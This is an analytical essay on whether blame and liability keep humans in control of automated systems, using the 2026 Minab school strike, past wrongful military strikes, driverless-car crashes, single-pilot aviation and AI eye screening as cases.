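The strike came on a school day. According to AP's reconstruction of the morning, when news came that bombs were falling on Tehran, teachers phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. Accounts of when the missiles arrived range from about 10:45 to after 11:20. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, three hit the compound in rapid succession, and a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the school. Abdollah Karyanipak, whose sons aged seven and eight both died, told the Post that he was waiting for them at the front door when the attack began.

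Estimates of the death toll vary. Airwars, a London group that tracks harm to civilians, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian authorities have given figures from 155 to more than 175, according to Foreign Policy In Focus. CNN, citing Iranian state media, reports that 168 children and 14 adults died. AP, also citing state media, reports 168 deaths in total, so somebody may have mistaken the total for the number of children. The Airwars range is the best supported because it starts from a list of names.

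### Whether people or software failed

The first detailed accounts of the Iran school strike blamed people. One government official told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was "colossal negligence". Less than three weeks after the strike, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that the base had probably been on a target list the United States had compiled over decades. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake, because a closer comparison of satellite images or simply an internet search could have revealed the school.

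In September, Bloomberg published an account that gave software a larger role. According to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), officials familiar with the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry described a chain of failures that included outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired US Army general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

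These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. There is no public evidence that an image-recognition model labelled the school a naval base. People made that error and then failed to correct it. If Bloomberg is right, Maven passed the false entry on as a recommendation, as it would have done with a true one. Maven also helped commanders attack far more places in a day, and Defense One argues that this let targeting move faster than people could validate the targets.

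Commanders may also have refused very few targets. The Decoder reports that Claude, used inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, about as many as American forces struck. If both figures were exact and described the same targets, commanders approved nearly everything the software suggested. However, reporters may have used one rough figure for both.

Lack of time was only part of the problem. Staff had years to correct the database entry, and an extra hour would not have helped a reviewer who looked only at the database, though five minutes with a public map might have been enough. Commanders also had more choice than the Patriot crew of 2003, who had about a minute to respond to what looked like an incoming missile, because the United States chose when to begin this war. Surprise is valuable in an opening attack, but a building in Minab could still have been struck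 the next day.

If CNN's sources are right, commanders went ahead despite a software warning that the information was old, which isn't typical automation bias either. They had the authority to wait and a reason to, so their approval looks more like a bad decision than a formality. They accepted a risk that fell on other people. But the warnings may have covered hundreds of entries, in which case commanders would have learned little from them about this building.

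Lower-ranking officers may have had much less control. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, says operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review intelligence (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). He adds that when software does so much of the work of combining intelligence, a single design flaw can cause outsized problems.

### The unpublished inquiry

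Within a week of the strike, the US military had completed the first two stages of its standard damage assessment, which indicated that American forces had hit the school. The Pentagon then asked a general from outside Central Command to investigate independently. The general submitted findings in April, and Central Command has kept them since.

Military leaders had not ordered the usual third stage of the assessment by early July, CNN's sources said. In that stage, DIA analysts examine all the relevant images and intelligence together. A US official told CNN that the independent inquiry replaced this stage and that the two could not run at the same time. One of the sources disagreed and said the Pentagon was "in damage control".

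In 2025 the DIA carried out such a review after American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and its findings undermined President Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. According to CNN's source, leaders at the Pentagon and Central Command did not want a repeat. If that is true, fear of political blame made them less willing to find out why their forces had hit a school.

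Trump first blamed Iran. In June he said, "I don't think it was us". In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause, but doubted that any report could be conclusive. Cooper told Congress in May that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. Hegseth said the findings would come out "when the appropriate time is right". AP notes that the Pentagon, by contrast, took less than a month to accept responsibility for a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

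Members of Congress have mostly had to ask for information by letter. In March, more than 120 Democrats wrote to Hegseth about the use of AI in the Iran strikes. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that more than two dozen Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, called in July for the findings within a week and for a plan to prevent another such strike. Kaine asked what procedure analysts could use to report doubts about a target, why the school had stayed on the list, and who still had to sign off on the report. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, also said Congress had not received enough information.

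In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg story that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect the school report's release before the elections on 3 November. The report had been nearly finished for months. O'Connor wrote in late November that the Pentagon had still not released it.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) says the mission concluded that American forces had aimed at the school building, rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the base. This is consistent with the outdated entry, since planners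 can deliberately target a building and still be wrong about what it is.

### What Central Command changed

Central Command has not published the inquiry, but it has strengthened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting from September. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir also made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian or military. Analysts also have more publicly available information about civilian activity near targets.

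These tighter rules are a useful test of accountability pressure because fear of hitting friendly forces cannot explain them. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the Air Force had its own aircrew to protect, but the dead in Minab were Iranian civilians. Commanders may have felt remorse, or wanted to stop wasting expensive missiles on the wrong buildings. But condemnation at home and abroad is also a likely cause, even though the government had not officially accepted responsibility.

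The clearest result was more automation. This could strengthen human judgement, because an alert based on a public map would give a reviewer something to compare with the database. It could also let reviewers concentrate on the risky cases, as in the insurance example. If the software flagged 100 out of 1,000 planned targets, ten analysts working for 24 hours would have nearly two and a half hours for each, compared with about 14 minutes if they reviewed all 1,000. This extra time would largely disappear if the database were so out of date that the software flagged most of its entries.

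The data have only partly improved. Maven cannot correct the official database, so a false entry can remain there after Maven flags it. A lasting fix would require the Pentagon to connect its separate databases and finish replacing MIDB. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the system in 2020, six years before the strike. This suggests that criticism from auditors was not enough to get them fixed.

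There is less evidence that blame restored human judgement. A stricter procedure for refreshing targets should make people look again before a strike, not just add a signature. But the published accounts do not cover how long reviewers now have, whether there are more of them, or whether a commander can still override a warning to save time. The override matters most, because commanders reportedly ignored warnings before Minab, and new alerts will do little good if commanders can dismiss them as easily.

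The Pentagon may also find it easier to improve software than to expand its supply of skilled people, because Palantir can change a program in months and a good targeting analyst takes years to train. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. Since then, staff cuts have stopped civilian-protection teams from updating the lists of places that American forces must not strike.

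Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI features that protect civilians and so don't get them. Central Command apparently did ask for such features after Minab. Lewis thinks it matters less whether a human or a machine decides than whether anyone checks the result afterwards, because a military can't learn from its mistakes without checking. The inquiry had interviewed service members involved in the strike, but CNN's sources said in July that only a handful of officers could see the interviews. Other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran at the time.

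## How often anyone is punished for a wrongful strike

Officers judge the risk of punishment partly by what happened to colleagues who made similar mistakes. If commanders and courts seldom punish anyone for a wrongful strike, fear of punishment should do little to keep humans in control of later strikes. The record is easiest to interpret where people clearly made the decision to attack, because nobody could blame a machine.

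| Strike | Deaths | Official finding | Punishment | Compensation | Political consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, Persian Gulf, 1988 | 290 | Crew mistook a climbing airliner for an attacking fighter | None | $61.8 million to Iranian families in 1996 | Iran sued at the International Court of Justice |
| Kunduz hospital, Afghanistan, 2015 | 42 | Human error, equipment failures and breaches of the rules of engagement | 16 people, up to a two-star general: reprimands, suspensions, removal from command | $6,000 per death, $3,000 per injury | US president apologised |
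| Hawija, Iraq, 2015 | At least 70 | Intelligence services missed a large store of explosives | None known | €4.4 million for community projects, nothing for individuals | Independent commission; ministers apologised |
| Kabul, Afghanistan, 2021 | 10 | Errors, but no negligence or breach of law | None | Payments offered, amount undisclosed | US defence secretary apologised |
| World Central Kitchen convoy, Gaza, 2024 | 7 | Mistaken identity and serious failures, but no suspected crime | Five officers, up to a major general: two removals, three reprimands | None known | Condemnation from close allies |

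At least 419 people died in these five strikes, and there is no sign that anyone faced a criminal trial for them.

During a gun battle with Iranian boats, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The ship's computer had correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed, but the crew reported that the plane was descending towards them. A general recommended a letter of censure for the ship's air-defence coordinator, but Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci dropped it. The captain later received a medal for his service in command. American courts rejected the families' claims, so their compensation came from a settlement between the American and Iranian governments.

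In Kunduz, an American gunship fired for 30 minutes on a hospital run by Doctors Without Borders, killing 42 people, including 14 of the organisation's staff. According to US Central Command (CENTCOM 2016), the crew had meant to hit a site about 400 metres away, and nobody involved knew they were attacking a hospital. The Greenfield Recorder (2016) reported that investigators concluded the commanders should have known. General Joseph Votel said the failures were not a war crime because that label is typically for intentional acts, which is the leniency towards honest mistakes that Heller described. Payments of $6,000 for each death came to about $250,000, less than a twentieth of the $5.7 million the Pentagon approved to rebuild the hospital.

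An American drone strike in Kabul hit a white Toyota and killed three men and seven children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, blamed a series of errors, including a failure to notice a child just before the strike, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021). He recommended no discipline but told reporters that he had not ruled it out, because accountability was "commander business", as Air Force Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* reported. The commanders also recommended none, and Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin approved their recommendations, according to Baldor (2021), in *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians*.

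The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) acted fastest, dismissing a major and a reserve colonel four days after killing the World Central Kitchen workers. It said the attack had broken standard procedures, Michigan Public (2024) reported. The IDF's *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents* (2026) explains why military prosecutors decided against a criminal investigation. It says soldiers saw a gunman on an aid truck, concluded that Hamas had seized the convoy, tracked the vehicles for about half an hour and tried without success to reach the charity. World Central Kitchen called this account untrue and asked for an independent investigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

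### Punishment for breaking procedure

Punishment seems to depend more on whether investigators found that somebody had broken a rule than on how many people died. Five officers were punished over seven deaths in Gaza, but nobody was punished over 290 deaths in the Persian Gulf. Investigators found broken rules in the Kunduz and World Central Kitchen cases, and some officers lost their posts. In the Vincennes and Kabul cases, they found errors but largely excused the people who had made them, given what those people believed at the time.

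Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and an army that wants to protect its officers can decline to find a breach. But if the pattern is real, an officer who attacks the wrong building is fairly safe from punishment after following every step, but not after skipping one. Blaming officers for skipped steps, rather than for the error itself, only gives them a reason to complete the steps. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a target that software recommended can complete the same form as one who spends an hour.

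### A mistake that stayed secret for four years

The Hawija bombing shows how one institution handled a failure before and after the public learned of it. On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives stored there blew up with far more force than planners expected and destroyed hundreds of buildings. *Ten years after Hawija*, by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, puts the death toll above 85. Within two weeks of the strike, the defence minister, Jeanine Hennis, received an American report that described up to 74 deaths as credible. In October 2019, Dutch journalists revealed their country's role.

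The Dutch Ministry of Defence's letter to parliament, *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2025) ("Combating international terrorism"), describes how Dutch oversight of air strikes changed after the Hawija attack. In June 2015, Dutch officers at the coalition's air headquarters could stop an attack by playing a "red card", but they could hardly assess the American intelligence behind it. They persuaded the Americans to move the Hawija attack from nine in the evening to just before midnight, when fewer people would be outside. From July 2015, the ministry sent more experts to the headquarters. When Dutch aircraft returned for a second tour in 2018, a designated Dutch officer had to approve each attack, with advice from specialists such as a pilot, a lawyer and an intelligence officer.

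Before the public knew about Hawija, the Dutch had already replaced a veto over strikes with a requirement for approval, and had given the approver better information. After 2019 the government apologised, published data on its air strikes, opened a website for reporting civilian deaths and paid for projects in the town. It also promised to make the approval team standard on relevant missions. Most of these later steps improved openness more than control over attacks.

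The ministry gave its officers more power to refuse a strike even though nobody is known to have lost a job over Hawija and few outsiders were asking questions. This counts against the idea that officials strengthen human control mainly when they face blame. Fear of blame may still have played a part, because officials knew that dozens of civilians had probably died and that the news could come out. The ministry credits experience gained during the mission, but it wrote this ten years later, when it had an interest in showing that it had learned.

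Hennis was no longer defence minister when the independent commission found that she had repeatedly misinformed parliament about the Hawija bombing. DutchNews.nl's *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025) reports that she had told members the pilot could have aborted the mission over concerns about the risks. The pilot had no say, so she had described a human safeguard that did not exist. She had resigned in 2017 over a mortar accident that killed two Dutch soldiers in Mali, and was the United Nations' envoy to Iraq when the Hawija story broke.

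A later minister, Ruben Brekelmans, travelled to Iraq in January 2026 and apologised for "an error based on inaccurate intelligence", according to Shafaq News' *Netherlands admits “error” in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike* (2026). The government still maintains that the strike was lawful. In June his successor, Dilan Yeşilgöz, again refused to pay individual victims, arguing that this could set a precedent and would be hard to carry out, De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Defensie blijft tegen individuele compensatie Hawija* (2026) reported. Individual payments are hard to carry out after more than a decade, but the government was largely responsible for the delay that made them harder.

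### Why these cases do not give a punishment rate

Nobody seems to have published a reliable rate of prosecution or discipline for wrongful strikes. The closest thing to a count comes from the journalist Azmat Khan, who obtained the Pentagon's assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties from the air war against Islamic State. She reported in The New York Times in 2021 that none included a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action. Commanders could have recorded some penalties elsewhere, and many of the reports may have concerned lawful strikes. But if punishment were common, some record of it should have appeared in so many files.

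Israel's figures are harder to interpret. The IDF says its fact-finding body has reviewed about 150 incidents since the war in Gaza began. In August 2026 it announced decisions on five of them, two of which led to criminal investigations. These figures don't give a punishment rate, because an investigation is not a conviction and the army chose which decisions to announce together. One of the two investigations concerns the killing of 15 people, including medics, in March 2025. The army had said their vehicles approached suspiciously without emergency signals, but backtracked after footage showed the lights flashing, according to PBS News.

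The five strikes in the table are a poor sample because they are famous. Six of the seven World Central Kitchen dead were foreigners from countries friendly to Israel, and Israel Hayom (2024) reported that Israel's closest allies condemned the strike. A strike that kills an unknown family, with no charity or camera nearby, may never lead to an inquiry, so the table probably overstates how often officers are disciplined. It could also understate how often people are punished. People remember the Kabul strike partly because nobody was punished, and a case in which a soldier was convicted of deliberately killing civilians would be listed as murder rather than as a mistaken strike.

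A rough calculation shows how much obscurity could matter. If one wrongful strike in ten led to a serious inquiry, and two inquiries in five led to discipline, as in the table, an officer responsible for a wrongful strike would have a 4% chance of a penalty. That penalty would have to be 25 times as heavy as a certain one to have the same expected severity. However, officers may overestimate their chances of getting caught, and a low rate of punishment could partly mean that the threat works and leaves few careless officers to punish.

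### The American programme to protect civilians

Governments can also change the pressure on officers without changing any criminal law. In August 2022 the Pentagon published a plan to reduce civilian harm, with 133 actions due by the end of September 2025. The Pentagon put specialists in the regional commands, set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and began building a database of incidents. It also trained "red teams" to challenge a target's identification before a strike. A red team can give the approving officer an independent reason to refuse the strike without threatening anyone with punishment.

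The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed more than half of the plan's 11 objectives, but slow hiring and weak direction had delayed the work. People who tested the database found it unusable. That month, the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army secretary separately proposed drastic cuts to the programme. By April 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision, but officials had already dismantled much of the programme. The Army had stopped paying for the database, the steering committee no longer met and many specialists had left.

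Senior officers had argued against this. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), which carries reporting by ProPublica, says Hegseth polled commanders on whether to cut 65% of the staff, keep one small office in Washington, or abolish the programme. Nine chose the 65% cut, and two rejected all three options and asked to keep everything. The programme nevertheless shrank from just under 200 people to about two dozen by the start of the Iran war. Central Command had asked to keep all 16 of its specialists and said it needed at least nine, but it had one.

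Officials told ProPublica that Hegseth considered the focus on civilians "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality". He later promised generals that he would end "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". The Army called the programme redundant. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, told the inspector general that the department was still obeying the law because the centre had full-time staff and a senior official was responsible for civilian casualties. He added that policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities.

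The argument that the programme is redundant has some force, since lawyers already review targets and the law of war applies with or without it. But Central Command, which would have been well placed to notice duplicated work, warned of "an increased risk of target misidentification". The inspector general also rejected Colby's legal argument, because the law requires the senior official to oversee a working policy as well as hold the post.

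The effect of the cuts on the review of strikes is hard to measure. The outdated entry behind the Minab strike had survived the years when the programme was growing, so a larger staff might not have caught it. However, Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the administration made other changes in the same direction, such as lowering the level of authority needed to use lethal force and broadening the categories of targets.

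The damage to investigations after a strike is clearer. According to The Intercept (2026), the commander of the Iran war said in May that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept noted that the abandoned database could have helped. Its *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) adds that the centre cut most of its staff while developing an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

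In April 2026, after Minab, Colby proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff. One defence official credited the commanders with keeping it alive, but they had made the same case a year earlier and lost. Criticism abroad and questions from Congress probably changed the outcome. Colby wrote in his memo that the smaller staff could handle investigations, reports to Congress and payments to victims, all of which come after a strike. His proposal would also let regional commands rebuild their teams, which could restore some scrutiny before strikes. In August, Defense One still described the revival as a possibility.

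### Careers, shame and conscience

Officers may fear penalties imposed outside court. Fox News' *About 16 military disciplines in Afghanistan hospital attack* (2016) pointed out, about Kunduz, that a reprimand or suspension can effectively end a military career. Losing a career after 20 years of service is a serious penalty, even if it looks trivial beside 42 deaths. Doctors Without Borders thought the punishments were unlikely to deter anyone, and a nurse who had lost an arm and an eye wanted a trial in Afghanistan. But the charity was judging the penalties' fairness as well as their effectiveness, and a penalty that is much too light for the victims can still frighten an officer.

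The other cases make career damage look less certain. The captain of the Vincennes received a medal, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody over the Kabul strike. Public shame is also weaker when the public doesn't know whom to blame. CENTCOM removed service members' names from its Kunduz report, and the IDF identified officers only by post and rank in its statement on the World Central Kitchen strike. Colleagues would still know who they were, and an officer may care more about their opinion than about press coverage.

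Career pressure can also discourage careful review. An officer whose promotion depends on superiors who treat caution as political correctness may worry more about delaying a strike than about approving a bad one. The commanders who defended the civilian-protection programme took some risk in contradicting Hegseth, and after he overruled them, they had to work with what was left of the programme.

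The commanders' resistance is still good evidence that something other than punishment restrains officers. They wanted to keep people whose job included challenging the commanders' choice of targets, while the defence secretary was reducing the pressure to do so. Conscience may be part of the reason, as it may have been when the Dutch officers asked for a later attack on Hawija. The commanders argued in memos that the programme made their forces more precise and more lethal. They may have chosen that argument to persuade Hegseth, but officers also have a professional interest in hitting the right target, and veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan had seen civilian deaths help insurgents recruit.

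Conscience depends on what an officer knows, though. The crew over Kunduz believed they were firing at insurgents, and the Israeli officers believed they were tracking Hamas. Officers who expect to feel guilty about a mistake may insist on checking the target again, but they are more likely to do so if they know how often earlier strikes went wrong. The Pentagon's database was supposed to collect that information.

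## What happened in cars, aircraft and medicine

Armies seldom punish anyone for a wrongful strike, so military cases show little about what institutions do when blame is likely and expensive. Road accidents and medical errors are more informative because victims can sue and sometimes win a great deal of money. They also provide a test of two predictions from the insurance example, that humans stop controlling the machine once somebody else pays for its errors and that they stop once it becomes more accurate.

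### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, according to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she began to steer only 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

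The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that a mobile phone had distracted Vasquez throughout the trip, and named this as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* reports that Uber's test vehicles had 37 other crashes and incidents in the 18 months before Herzberg died.

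Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. The following year they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Under the plea agreement, the conviction would become a misdemeanour if Vasquez completed probation, according to ABC15.

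This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, but Vasquez had more control than the Patriot crews or the pilots of Flight 447. An attentive driver could probably have braked in the 5.6 seconds before the crash. Uber contributed by giving one person the job of watching a car that seldom needed help and not checking whether that person was watching. The death did lead Uber to add human supervision, with two people in each car when it resumed testing that December, but it sold the business two years later.

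The prosecution did not lead the rest of the industry to keep safety drivers. In October 2020, Alphabet's Waymo opened a taxi service to the public in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel, less than a month after DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reported the charge.

### When there is no driver to blame

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was also running driverless taxis when one of them injured a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. Another vehicle had hit the woman first. The Cruise car then struck her, failed to detect that she was underneath it, and dragged her 20 feet as it pulled over. California withdrew the company's permit and Cruise stopped operating, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

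Because there was no safety driver, the blame went to the company and its managers. The chief executive resigned and Cruise dismissed nine other senior people. Federal regulators fined the company $1.5 million for incomplete reporting. It paid another $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge that it had given them a false record that left out the dragging, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Both penalties were for hiding what happened, not for the crash. They were tiny for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion, and losing the permit and the trust of regulators cost far more.

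Cruise put people back behind the wheel when it returned to the roads in 2024, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December. This is one of the clearer cases of accountability pressure bringing back human drivers. But it affected only the company that had the accident and misled its regulators, while Waymo kept operating without drivers in the same city.

Tesla's case tests whether having a human supervise the system protects the company from liability. Its Autopilot system steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver is supposed to supervise. In April 2019 George McGee was using it in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. His car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible.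 According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla must pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

McGee's share of the blame reduced what Tesla owed by an estimated 26%. If $42.6 million is 33% of the compensation, the full amount was about $129 million. With the same punitive damages, Tesla would have owed about $329 million instead of $243 million if it had been wholly responsible. The reduction is close to the 21% fall in blame that Awad and colleagues measured and far below the 80% assumed in the insurance example. However, this is only one verdict, and a jury might have set different punitive damages if there had been no driver.

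Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, and dozens of similar cases are pending, according to Electrek (2026). Tesla's appeal is also pending. Electrek reports that Florida's attorney general wants the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. If the verdict survives, carmakers could reduce their exposure either by making sure that drivers watch the road or by building cars safe enough not to need a driver.

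### Laws that name someone responsible

Britain and Germany have tried to settle responsibility before driverless cars become common. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", to answer for how an approved car drives itself. A person in the driving seat may have to take over when the car signals, but cannot be prosecuted for how it drives before then. A 2018 law makes the insurer compensate victims first and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. The 2024 Act also makes it a crime for a company to falsify or withhold safety information, as Cruise did in the United States.

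Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving instead requires each driverless vehicle to have a human "technical supervisor", who can switch it off remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes when it is stuck. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously. The vehicle's registered keeper is liable for injuries even without proof of fault, and must have insurance that also covers the supervisor.

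The British approach removes the crumple zone for driving offences, because prosecutors cannot charge the person in the seat for what the software did. The German supervisor could still become a crumple zone. Someone who oversees many cars and sees each one only when it signals for help has little chance of preventing a sudden accident, but is the obvious person for investigators to question. The compulsory insurance covers the supervisor's financial risk but not the risk of a criminal charge.

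Moving liability does not appear to be enough to remove drivers. If it were, Germany should have been among the first countries to do without them, but five years after its law took effect, it has no driverless services on the scale of the American ones. Britain is a weaker test because its government did not plan to bring the whole Act into force until the second half of 2027.

### Driverless taxis in late 2026

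Waymo, the largest American robotaxi service, has spread without a national law like either of these. By September 2026 it was operating in 14 cities (Compton (2026), *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard (2026)) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that month, or about 51,000 a day, but that its cars now drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger. In October Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage across five areas (Lambert (2026), *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

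Waymo still employs people who give guidance when a car's software can't work out how to proceed, but nobody watches each car or can take over in time to prevent a sudden crash. When the company removed the driver, it also lost the person who could have shared the blame. Liability moved because the human left, which reverses the usual prediction that humans leave after liability moves.

Waymo could afford this because its driverless cars lead to few injury claims. In a 2024 study, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re examined liability claims from 25.3 million driverless miles. They found two injury claims, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers over the same distance. Waymo benefits from this result, but Swiss Re has a financial reason to be accurate, because insurers lose money when they underestimate claims.

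As a car gets safer, liability gives the company less financial reason to keep a safety driver. Suppose a driver costs $30 an hour, an invented figure, and the car averages 15 mph, which makes the cost $2 a mile. Suppose also that every death costs the company $243 million, as in the Tesla verdict, and that a safety driver would prevent all of them. American roads see about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. Without a safety driver, a car with that record would cost the company about $2.90 a mile in verdicts, so the driver would be worth paying for. If the car killed a fifth as often, verdicts would cost about 58 cents a mile, and the company would save money by removing the driver.

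Even very heavy liability therefore stops protecting the safety driver's job once the car is safe enough. The calculation overstates the benefit of safety drivers, since Vasquez did not prevent the death in Tempe. It also leaves out the risk of losing a permit, and losing its permit hurt Cruise more than any fine. But a company can respond to that risk by improving its software. After its cars drove past stopped school buses in Texas in 2025, Waymo issued a software recall and did not bring back drivers.

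### Why airliners still have two pilots

Large airliners need at least two pilots. European regulators have studied whether one pilot could fly alone while the other rests during the cruise, or whether a single pilot could handle the whole flight. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*, assessed the risks of both arrangements for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). They found that with current cockpits, a level of safety equal to that of two pilots "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" (quoted in AIN, 2025). EASA paused its work on new rules.

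The dangers were practical. A lone pilot might fall ill or fall asleep, and nobody would be there to catch the pilot's mistakes, according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). A lone pilot might also crash the plane deliberately, as a Germanwings co-pilot did in 2015 when he locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that, before reconsidering, EASA wants cockpits that can manage a pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic backups.

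Liability does not explain well why airliners have a second pilot. Under the Montreal Convention, which governs most international flights, an airline must pay up to roughly $200,000 for a passenger's death without proof of fault, and more unless it shows it was not negligent. These rules apply however many pilots are on board. An airline that wanted a pilot only to take the blame would need just one. Cutting the crew might make negligence easier to prove after a crash, but less so if the regulator had approved the smaller crew.

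Union pressure is a more serious rival explanation for the pause. Pilots' unions campaigned hard against the proposal, and AFM.aero presents the pause as following their opposition. AVweb notes that they were worried about jobs as well as safety. However, EASA had already written in January 2025 that cockpits would have to change first. The unions were campaigning by then too, so they may have influenced the agency, but it set a technical condition that better equipment could meet. The pilots' federation IFALPA goes further than EASA, arguing that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety. If a manufacturer builds a cockpit that meets EASA's conditions and the rule still doesn't change, union pressure will look like the better explanation.

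The second pilot is also a real human check, despite the failures on Flight 447. Both pilots can see the same instruments, have the training to judge them and can take the controls.

### The eye test that doctors do not read

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, but early treatment works well. In 2018 the FDA authorised software called IDx-DR, now LumineticsCore, that checks photographs of the eye for this damage. A clinic assistant takes the photographs. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months, and no doctor has to interpret the photographs.

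The manufacturer, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the system's errors and carries malpractice insurance. Its founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, has argued that family doctors should not be liable for a diagnosis they are not trained to make. This is the best civilian example of a liability transfer helping to take a human out of the decision. A clinic that bought the software but kept the liability would be responsible for results that nobody on its staff could check, and might well send its patients to a specialist instead.

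But the manufacturer had good evidence before it promised to accept liability. In a trial at ten primary-care sites, the system detected about 87% of patients who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of those who did not. It still missed about one case in eight, so accepting liability carried some risk. Many patients would otherwise have had no test, because people with diabetes often skip the trip to a specialist.

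The promise also didn't lead to rapid adoption. In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (2023), Kevin Wu and colleagues found only about 15,000 claims for AI tests of this kind in a very large database covering more than five years. Clinics also had to buy cameras, change their routines and get insurers to pay.

Radiologists, by contrast, still sign their reports, although the FDA has authorised hundreds of AI products for medical images. Most of these products mark suspicious areas or move urgent scans up the queue, and their makers generally leave the diagnosis and the liability for it with the doctor. The mock-jury studies suggest that jurors will think worse of a doctor who overrules software that turns out to be right.

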